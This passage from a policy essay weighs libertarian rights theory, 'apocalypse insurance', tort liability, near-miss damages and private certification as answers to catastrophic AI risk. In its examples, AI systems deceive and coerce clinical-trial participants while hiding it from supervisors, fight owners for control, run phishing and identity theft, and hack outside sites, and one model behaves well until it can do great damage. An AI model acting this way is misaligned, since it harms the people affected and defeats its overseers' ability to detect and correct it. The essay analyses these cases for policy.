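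A forecast of extinction could never meet this test. Rothbard's rules still give some protection against smoke or radiation, because the injured can eventually gather evidence and sue. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and Rothbard would not let anyone act on a mere probability beforehand, so the victims would never have a remedy. A critic on the economics site Econlib complained that Rothbard's conditions undo, in practice, the absolute right against pollution that he claimed to defend. The complaint has more force for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the proof.

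Rothbard replies that life is always risky and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. Waiting for an overt act leaves people more exposed to attackers but safer from nervous neighbours who might shoot first. He is partly right, but he goes too far when he denies that the law can reduce risk overall. Britain's 30 mph limit, for example, reduced road deaths. Rothbard would object that risk is subjective and that nobody can add it up across people, but it is possible to count deaths. He was also less relaxed about threats in 1963, when he condemned nuclear weapons because nobody can aim them only at aggressors.

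Once harm has occurred, Rothbard is tougher on defendants than ordinary law is. He discusses a shopkeeper who, during a riot, shot a plainclothes policeman whom he honestly mistook for a rioter. An appeals court excused the shopkeeper because he had acted reasonably, but Rothbard would have held him liable. He also holds owners responsible for domestic animals that stray onto a neighbour's land, and an AI model that got out of its developer's computers and wrecked a hospital's network would closely resemble a straying animal. But he thinks an employer should not be liable for wrongs that an employee commits without orders, so a follower of Rothbard would have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a domestic animal or an employee.

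In *The Great Fiction*, the libertarian philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe shares Rothbard's distrust of statistical proof but calls his test overly "objectivistic". Hoppe would consider the defendant's fault as well as what the defendant caused. Aaron Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, makes fault the basis of a right against risk itself. He defends a right not to have others impose risks negligently, recklessly or intentionally, along with a liberty to act in any way that doesn't do this. This answers Railton better than a threshold does. On Lercher's view, a sober driver who keeps to the limit violates nobody's rights, but a drunk driver does, even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

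Some AI developers would have difficulty defending their conduct under Lercher's test. In law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and disregard it. A company that carries on even though its senior staff put the chance of extinction at 10% certainly knows of the risk. It would have to argue that the risk is justified, usually because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system first. That is a fair defence if the company's own work does lower the total risk. But it is not enough that a rival would have imposed the same risk, just as a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying that somebody else was about to do it.

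Consent also matters to whether a risk violates someone's rights. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, a 1982 article in the Cato Institute's journal, treats dangers to employees and customers separately because they arise from agreements. It uses "imposed risk" for cases in which energy flows across a boundary and someone on the other side fears harm. An AI company's engineers have accepted a job and its customers have accepted terms of service, but their neighbours have agreed to nothing, and a pathogen or a sabotaged power station could physically injure them just as a factory could.

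### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 Nate Soares, who has since joined Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI, put the rights argument in economic terms, starting from the saying that one man's right to swing his fist ends where another man's nose begins. He argues that a factory owner whose lead dust poisons the child next door ought to pay for the damage, and that if the bill is high enough the owner will switch to another metal. Soares thinks anyone who could cause more damage than he can pay for ought to carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the gains if his gamble succeeds and his neighbours bear the losses if it fails, which Soares calls "theft with extra steps". For the same reason, Soares describes limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, as a subsidy for risk. Nozick would have agreed, since in his minimal state a corporation's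 liability to outsiders has no limit.

Ordinary insurance fails when the danger is extinction. An insurer would sell a policy for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares concludes that the developer must instead pay the people at risk, before any disaster, in exchange for their accepting the risk. He compares this to the tiny chance that an aircraft will fall on the houses below. In principle, airlines could pay householders a tiny sum for that risk, and would then save money by making their planes safer.

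This is a price for permission, not strictly insurance, because nobody pools losses or makes a claim. It closely resembles Nozick's idea of paying everyone exposed to a risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil and the economist Robin Hanson have proposed charging for catastrophic risk through extra damages after smaller accidents, which would avoid billions of advance payments.

Soares uses apocalypse insurance to diagnose a problem, not as a policy proposal. He doubts that the world has the institutions to run it, and he agreed with readers who called it underspecified. He thinks developers could not afford to buy their neighbours' permission, so their present freedom depends on taking something without paying. Ideally, companies that refused to pay would lose their trading partners and nobody would need to use force, but he advocates a halt enforced by governments because governments are the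 tools that exist. A libertarian can accept the diagnosis and still reject the remedy, since a government with the power to halt AI might abuse that power.

### What the payment would be

A rough calculation puts the price of the risk of human extinction from AI at about $100 billion a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. World output is about $100 trillion a year. If the world is worth twenty years of output, or $2,000 trillion, a 0.38% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $7.6 trillion, spread over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100.

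Twenty years of world output is only $250,000 for each of 8 billion people. When American regulators decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each death prevented at around $10 million or a little more. The figure comes largely from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying on the job, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that value, a 0.38% risk of death costs $38,000 a person, or about $304 trillion for everyone.

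The table also shows the effect of a 10% risk and of a 3% risk, which was the median estimate of the specialists in the same tournament.

| Chance of extinction | Total if the world is worth 20 years of output | Total at $10 million a life | Payment per person at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $7.6 trillion | $304 trillion | $38,000 |
| 3% | $60 trillion | $2,400 trillion | $300,000 |
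| 10% | $200 trillion | $8,000 trillion | $1 million |

Changing the value assigned to a life multiplies the charge by 40, while going from the lowest estimate of the risk to the highest multiplies it by about 26. At $100 billion a year, the largest technology companies could together pay the charge and keep operating. They would also have a strong reason to be careful, since halving the risk would save them $50 billion a year. At $10 million a life, the same 0.38% forecast would cost them nearly $4 trillion a year, more than half of what the US federal government spends. That would amount to a ban, so whoever chooses the valuation decides whether the industry survives.

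Neither valuation is obviously right. The $10 million figure reflects the wages of people in a rich country who face small risks, and most of the world's population is poorer and would accept far less money for the same risk. But the price of risk rises faster than the risk itself. Someone who would take $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a 1 in 2 chance. Both calculations also leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born. Soares would include humanity's entire possible future, which makes the price too high for anyone to pay.

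A developer might offer to pay out of future profits instead. Soares would let companies borrow against their success, but this creates a loophole. A company that expected AI to create almost unlimited wealth could promise the public an extra 1% of it, which on paper would be worth far more than $100 billion a year. The company would then continue as before, having paid with money that will exist only if the gamble succeeds. But if nobody may pay this way, the charge could prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and a 99% chance of ending poverty and disease.

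### Disputed probabilities and invented externalities

These calculations assume an agreed probability. Soares suggests that large prediction markets could supply one. But a trader who bets on the end of the world cannot collect if he wins, so the person who doubts the danger has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a doubter, paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The price of such a bet reflects interest rates and trust between the bettors as well as the risk. Without a good market price, an official would have to choose the probability, and he could punish a company for harm it had not done and might never do.

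Libertarians have good reason to dislike charging people for the risks they impose. On the lower valuation, anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. But people can defend themselves without knowing the exact odds. If a stranger points a revolver at someone and says he has forgotten how many chambers are loaded, the victim can knock it aside without working out a probability. Uncertainty about the odds therefore makes it hard to set a price, but does less to weaken the case for stopping the act. AI sceptics make a different objection, that the technology isn't dangerous, and only evidence about the technology can settle that.

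Some libertarians distrust the word "externality" because anyone who wants to restrict a neighbour's freedom can invent a cost and demand that the neighbour pay it. A preacher might say that homosexuality brings hurricanes on the whole city. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh points out that almost any activity imposes a "cost" on someone, since some people's happiness depends on living in a drug-free world or on nobody developing the Grand Canyon. Counting all these costs would leave people with no freedom.

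Rothbard's requirement of physical invasion excludes disapproval and hurt feelings, because the person who suffers them has lost nothing that belonged to him. Death from an engineered virus easily meets the requirement. The preacher's hurricane would meet it too if it had the cause he claims, but he is wrong about what causes hurricanes. To deal with claims like his, a free society needs courts that can judge cause and effect and whose rulings people respect even when they lose. Someone who thinks AI doom is a fantasy will put Soares in the same category as the preacher. The objection therefore rules out many bad claims, but it cannot show that the claim about AI is one of them.

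A developer might also ask for credit for the benefits that strangers receive, and argue that if AI cures diseases, perhaps the public owes the company money. Someone who judges policies by their results should count the cures, as Marc Andreessen does when he warns that delay will lead to deaths. A strict believer in rights cannot, because on that view giving people something they did not ask for does not put them in debt, and nobody may risk one person's life to save another's. A libertarian who rejects safety rules even when they would do good cannot consistently use the good that AI will do to justify gambling with other people's lives.

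### Refusals and gradual loss

If a developer needs everyone's permission, a single refusal stops the project. Some people would refuse for religious reasons, and others would demand a fortune. A poor person might accept a noticeable chance of death for $1 million, but someone who already has $50 million may refuse the same risk at any price. A rule that gives each of 8 billion people a veto would also stop all airline flights.

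Nozick would let people cross a boundary without permission, provided they pay compensation, in some cases where asking first would be impossible or very expensive. He would not extend this to acts that people fear even when they expect compensation. Asking 8 billion people is clearly impractical, which supports the developer's case. Public fear weakens that case, since most Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival, although the Quinnipiac poll did not ask whether money would reassure them. An intermediate rule could set a standard payment for everyone, but then some people would face a risk of death for a price they had rejected. Libertarians object to compulsory purchase of land for the same reason, even though it does not threaten the owner's life.

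The rights argument is weakest against a slow loss of human control in which nobody attacks anyone. Suppose AI systems gradually become better than people at every job. They, or the companies that own them, outbid everyone else for land and energy, until people own very little and decide nothing important. Rothbard argues that someone who takes a razor-blade seller's customers by offering a better blade commits no aggression, because he destroys the value of the business without touching the property. Mill also held that disappointed competitors have no right to protection from such losses, unless the winner used force or fraud. On these principles, workers who banded together to force the AI systems' owners to stop would be the aggressors.

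One reply is that people can lose their jobs without losing their property. Someone who owns land or shares can live on the rent or dividends, and the law would still forbid the machines to steal. This protects only people who own property and keep it. An AI system far more persuasive than any human salesman could talk people into selling their property through legal contracts. Libertarian law could forbid extreme manipulation if it counts as fraud or mind control, which it might, but advertising is legal and there is no clear line between advertising and extreme manipulation.

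Nozick helps a little more with things nobody yet owns, such as the resources of other planets. He held that a person may not claim unowned things if doing so leaves others worse off than when they were free to use them. That might entitle everyone to some share of the resources AI makes accessible, but it would not give people back their jobs or influence, because they never had a right to either.

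## Liability for AI harms instead of regulation in advance

Someone who distrusts both official forecasts and official vetoes can turn to tort liability, an older remedy that makes whoever causes an injury pay for it. A developer needs nobody's permission to train or sell a model, no agency has to write standards, and the developer owes nothing until the model hurts someone. This suits both strict believers in rights and followers of Hayek. For those who fear regulatory capture, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that an industry may find many courts in many states harder to influence than one central agency, although it can still lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits.

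Liability also lets people with opposite forecasts accept the same rule. Developers will rarely have to pay if AI proves as safe as Adam Thierer expects, and they will pay more the more damage it does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro in New York, has worked out the most detailed plan for using tort law against an AI catastrophe. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he counts this room for disagreement as a main advantage over regulation, which requires people to agree on the size of a risk before they can decide how strict to be.

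### How liability makes a firm careful

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gives the standard economic account in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008). A firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the ideal x minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for any harm, so its own expected cost is the same sum and it chooses the ideal x. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at the ideal x, the firm will spend exactly that much to avoid paying damages.

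Strict liability and negligence can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion after the cost of every reasonable precaution, but would still cause $12 billion in expected harm to third parties. Under negligence, the developer would release it because a careful firm owes nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would hold it back because releasing it would lose $2 billion on average. Courts rarely ask whether an activity was worthwhile in the first place. Weil observes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a heavy car.

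Shavell adds that research and development is hard to include in a standard of care. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A negligence rule mostly rewards a company for using well-established safeguards. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that only strict liability gives a company a reason to look for better ones.

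Van der Merwe and colleagues object that strict liability could also stop useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm it does while other people enjoy some of the benefits without paying. Weil replies that the government should reward those benefits separately, with grants, tax credits and prizes. Many economists would agree, but a libertarian who turned to liability to avoid government programmes may not want a liability system that depends on one.

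### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best when companies know more than officials, as AI developers do. On AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil was asked whether others might know better than the labs and answered, "I don't think Congress knows better." But labs can still know too little, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn of a "winner's curse", in which the company most eager to release a model is the one that most underestimates its dangers. Liability would then rely on that company's judgement.

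Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes. A frontier developer can compensate the customers of a bank that its model hacked, but not the victims of an engineered pandemic.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when firms can escape lawsuits for the harm they cause. Someone who loses her bank login to a hacker may never learn that AI played a part, and many losses are too small to justify going to court. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If only one victim in ten wins compensation, a court can award ten times the harm, so that the firm pays for the full harm on average. When a criminal misuses an AI system, a court may also decide that the criminal's choice relieves the developer of responsibility. Some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable even for foreseeable misuse, and a conservative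 who approves of those decisions will ask why AI developers should pay for hacking.

Liability costs little to run until someone gets hurt, while an agency must also inspect firms that never hurt anyone. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, and by the estimates Shavell cites, the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. A regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to inspect might be fairly cheap too, so liability would save less for AI than it does for accidents among millions of drivers.

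Shavell concluded that society is right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. His analysis supports the free-market preference for lawsuits over most of what AI does, but it does not support relying on lawsuits alone to prevent a catastrophe.

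### Damage beyond what a company can pay

In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), injurers who might cause more harm than their assets could cover take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. Dean Ball gives the example of an $800 billion company and a $5 trillion cyberattack. A safeguard that cut the damage to $1 trillion would not save the company any money, because it would go bankrupt either way.

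Ordinary insurance covers too little to help. Weil believes current policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Shavell's list of possible remedies includes safety regulation, criminal penalties and a minimum asset requirement for anyone who takes part in the activity. Libertarians will probably dislike all of these, and the asset requirement would keep out small competitors.

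### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes two changes to the law. The more modest is to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a legal category that already includes storing explosives and keeping wild animals. People who carry out such activities are strictly liable for the harm that results. Someone injured by an AI system would therefore not have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Victims usually have to do this now, which is very hard when even the developer does not know how to make the system safe.

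Weil's bolder change concerns punitive damages, which courts set above the victim's loss to punish or deter. Since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, he would make a company pay for the risk of one when its model does limited harm that could easily have been far worse. Damages can still be collected then because the company and the court still exist. The amount would depend on how much catastrophic risk the company took and on whether the steps that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have reduced that risk.

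Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

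This simple calculation works only if the company could be sure a near miss would occur. If the deception had a 50% chance of ending in a lawsuit, a company planning the release would expect to pay $1 billion for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, the court would divide the $2 billion expected loss by the probability of a near miss and award $4 billion.

That correction matters a great deal when the danger is extinction. For illustration, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million. The expected loss is $80 billion. If a near miss has only a 1% chance, the damages after it would have to reach $8 trillion to match that expected loss, which is ten times the value of the company in Ball's example. The table shows how the figure changes with the risk.

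| Chance that the model kills everyone | Expected loss | Damages needed if a near miss has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $8 trillion |

A large developer could pay $8 billion in damages or insure against them. Damages for a risk of 1 in 10 million would take the entire value of an $800 billion company, so it would pay nothing extra for a greater risk. Even if a near miss were certain, the company's entire value would cover damages only for risks up to 1 in 100,000. Near-miss damages would therefore charge companies in full for risks that most worried researchers would consider tiny, but far too little for the 10% risk that some of them fear. The threat of bankruptcy would still make a company more careful than it is now, but not nearly as careful as the danger requires.

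Weil's answer is to make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough capital, could not deploy the model. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation in advance. It gives up much of liability's appeal, since the developer now needs an insurer's permission and the government has to decide how much coverage is enough.

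Near-miss damages are also hard to reconcile with the principle that people should pay only for harm they cause. The drug company's victims lost $10 million, and the other $2 billion in damages is for deaths that never happened. Rothbard would reject this, because he demanded proof of actual harm. Nozick was more open to making people pay for the risks they impose, but he wanted the money to go to those who bore the risk. Weil would give each participant 200 times what they lost and give nothing to everyone else who was in danger.

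### Hanson's formula

Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar combination of strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson says he is less worried about this than some people are, but wants a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little damage if it is low. He expects many near misses, such as an AI that tries and fails to hide its plans, for every catastrophe.

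Hanson would calculate damages as D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, while M and F are set by policy, with M above zero and F above one. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, was negligently supervised, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

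Weil's clinical trial example shows how the formula works. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 5. The harm is $10 million, and N is 3 because the AI acted as an agent, had a wide range of abilities and deceived people. The damages come to $20 million × 125, or $2.5 billion, close to Weil's figure. If all eight conditions applied, the same harm would cost the company about $7.8 trillion.

Hanson wanted a formula because it limits what judges and juries can decide. It also lets a company work out its potential liability in advance, an advantage for anyone who values Hayek's ideal of known, general rules. Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives stealing and self-improvement the same weight, and a jury would still have to decide whether an AI that only partly rewrites itself counts as improving itself. Legislators would also have to choose M and F, and could set them so low that nothing changed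 or so high that nobody would build advanced AI. One writer on the forum LessWrong, in a reply also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took the idea for a near-total ban but came to prefer it to any likely pause.

Hanson's rule is unusual because it interests both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and an economist who doubts his forecasts. Yudkowsky said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

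### Juries and the Constitution

Ball's complaint about juries second-guessing engineers is a serious objection to negligence, because a jury must decide whether the developer should have trained or tested its model differently. Strict liability avoids that question, since the jury has to decide only whether the system caused the harm. But to set near-miss damages, the same jurors would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million, which changes the award a thousandfold in the example above.

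Weil replies that a regulator also has to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before anyone has seen how the system fails. Weil also argues that juries do not have to be accurate in each case so long as their mistakes cancel out, because a company decides how careful to be based on the average award. That would be true if the company could pay every award in full. But bankruptcy limits what it pays when awards are too high and does not raise awards that are too low, so the average payment would be too small even if juries' errors were unbiased.

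American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and Weil's trial participants would receive 200 times theirs. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil thinks a statute might meet some of the constitutional concerns by giving companies fair warning, but he does not expect judges to make the change themselves. In 1998, Shavell and a colleague urged courts to set punitive damages according to the chance of escaping payment, but the courts did not do so.

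### Whether liability can replace regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that a lawsuit can take years, so the technology may have changed completely by the time a court rules, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement that creates no new law. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, where no single person suffers an injury that a court could value.

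Weil agrees that courts may be too slow, so he wants legislatures to set the liability rules before anyone is hurt. The expectation of having to pay is enough to change a company's behaviour. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil also accepts that liability has several gaps. An American court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Safety research benefits every company, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Liability is also a weak restraint on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and whose officials respond more to politics than to money. That last gap will trouble libertarians most, since they usually fear the state's use of AI more than a company's.

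Kevin Frazier, the Cato scholar, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law at all. According to Weil's reply to him, Frazier argued in 2025 that society's norms about AI were still forming, that judges lacked the expertise, and that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small developers. He supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 that July.

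Weil uses the argument from uncertainty to support liability. If nobody agrees how dangerous AI is, he argues, a rule that charges for actual injuries makes more sense than one that requires agreement in advance. He also says that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem "entirely", because there is nothing to comply with and the company has the same reason to be careful everywhere. That goes too far, because states could still differ over who may sue and how much they can win, and a company that sells nationwide would have to plan for the most generous juries. Frazier is also right that legal fees can ruin a small firm even if it wins. But weak liability can also hurt small firms. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, complains that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model.

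Frazier also criticised a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil helped design. The bill would make an AI developer pay for harm caused by its system if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and no user or intermediary had intended or could have foreseen it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Without the bill, the victims may get nothing, because the user could not reasonably have foreseen this and they cannot name a precaution that the developer missed. This is among the easiest liability rules for a libertarian to accept, because the victims have lost property and would otherwise bear the loss themselves.

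### Hiding the warning signs

Near-miss damages work only if catastrophes tend to give warning. Weil concedes that liability would do little about an AI system that behaves perfectly until it can do enormous damage. Smaller failures do happen. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) mentions several cases in which frontier models hacked outside companies and government websites. Weil's scheme might apply to incidents like these, but nobody knows whether the most dangerous systems would fail this visibly before causing a catastrophe.

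A company might also prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The developer of the clinical-trial system could train it never to deceive patients without making it any less likely to deceive people about other things. Weil admits he worries about this, and proposes the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. But a jury would then have to judge how different training would have changed the model.

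Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may discourage developers from investigating or recording risks, because a victim's lawyer could use the records to show that the company knew about them. Strict liability helps because the company must pay whether or not it knew. Near-miss damages could bring the problem back, because the company's own tests would be the best evidence of how much catastrophic risk it took. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks. That requirement would solve the problem, but it is a form of regulation in advance.

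### How the idea has fared in law

California's SB 1047, the first major attempt to hold frontier AI developers responsible for catastrophic harm, would have required them to have safety plans and audits and to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Amendments in August 2024 narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Under the final version, he could seek penalties if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Writing for LawAI, a legal think tank, Weil called the bill's rules reasonable but also wanted strict liability.

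The amendments moved SB 1047 towards the free-market preference for penalties after harm, but they did not win over free-market critics such as Thierer and Ball. Critics often complained that a developer who published a model openly might be held liable for what strangers did with it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the law he signed a year later, fines companies up to $1 million for breaking its disclosure and reporting rules and creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

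Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. The professional would remain liable to the patient or client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, PYMNTS reports. The protection would not cover recklessness or self-driving vehicles, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025). A free-market reader can defend this as a sensible division of responsibility, because a doctor can read the description and decide whether to trust the tool. The bill would not address harm to strangers who never dealt with a professional.

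The AI LEAD Act, introduced that September by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, the conservative group that also promotes a right to compute, but that does not mean the council supports the bill. Victims could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is the kind of second-guessing Ball dislikes. The bill would also apply retroactively, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Most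 libertarians would find that unjust, because a company cannot obey a rule that does not yet exist. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had passed neither bill.

People are already suing AI companies as makers of defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring such claims over the Character.AI chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In St. Clair v. X.AI, described by the National Law Review, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request, and is suing only its maker. These cases will help determine whether software counts as a product and how far developers are liable for what their users do. But they involve harm to individuals, so they offer little guidance on catastrophes.

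In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This should worry a libertarian who prefers tort law to regulation, because it would excuse a merely careless company from paying for the most serious harms. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would instead make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, though strict liability alone would not ensure that they could pay.

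The incidents of 2026 revived the subject in Washington. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). At Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable" and urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Most Republicans on the panel talked instead about staying ahead of China.

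The strongest support for AI liability in Congress has therefore come from Democrats and from Hawley, a populist, rather than from the free-market Republicans whose principles it fits best. Not all of its supporters see it as a substitute for regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September 2026 combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models. A libertarian who supported the draft for its duty of care would also have had to accept a form of licensing.

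## Insurance and private certification of AI developers

Some free-market writers accept that somebody should check on AI developers before an accident, but they don't want a government agency to do it. They prefer private certifiers that compete for developers' business, or insurers that lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. Both proposals still need the state, to approve the certifiers or to make developers buy insurance, so some libertarians object to them, as do some safety advocates.

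### Ball's private certifiers

The fullest plan for private certification is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies assume that regulation must have only one supplier. He wants private bodies between the state and developers partly for political reasons and partly because he doubts that a government agency could do the job. For example, Congress has left the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, short of money and dependent on old computer systems, even though both parties support its work.

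Under Ball's plan, a legislature sets up a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a certifier and submits to an annual audit. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort when someone misuses its model and causes harm. The certifier can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards. The commission has no general power to write rules, but it reviews the certifiers periodically and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

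The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it does not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. It also excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model, so people defrauded by a model that escaped from a test could still sue.

Developers would gain predictable legal costs and a certificate to show cautious customers. Certifiers would gain a market, and the government could oversee AI without hiring many engineers. The public would get a yearly check on companies that might otherwise face none. But victims of misuse would usually lose their claim against the developer, often the only defendant with money.

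Ball defends this by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, even though he needed a phone to cheat them. Ball also imagines people with the minds of apes. One of them finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything people did with their new intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

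The comparison with the telephone is imperfect. A phone company does not listen to its customers' calls, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor for people who make them. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards that certification should encourage.

### What would keep certifiers strict

Developers have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Ball's proposal gives them a reason to avoid one known to be lax. If a developer with a lenient certifier causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and the certifier's other customers then lose their protection too.

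The commission might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one certifier might cover half the industry, and revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. But if revocation affected only future harms, the second developer could switch certifiers and lose very little. Catastrophes are also so rare that a lax certifier could operate for years without one. The commission would therefore have to judge certifiers by their methods rather than their results, which takes the kind of expertise Ball thinks governments struggle to use well.

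Certifiers may also depend on the companies they check. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry. These rules would not solve the problem of who pays for the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing used in METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents.

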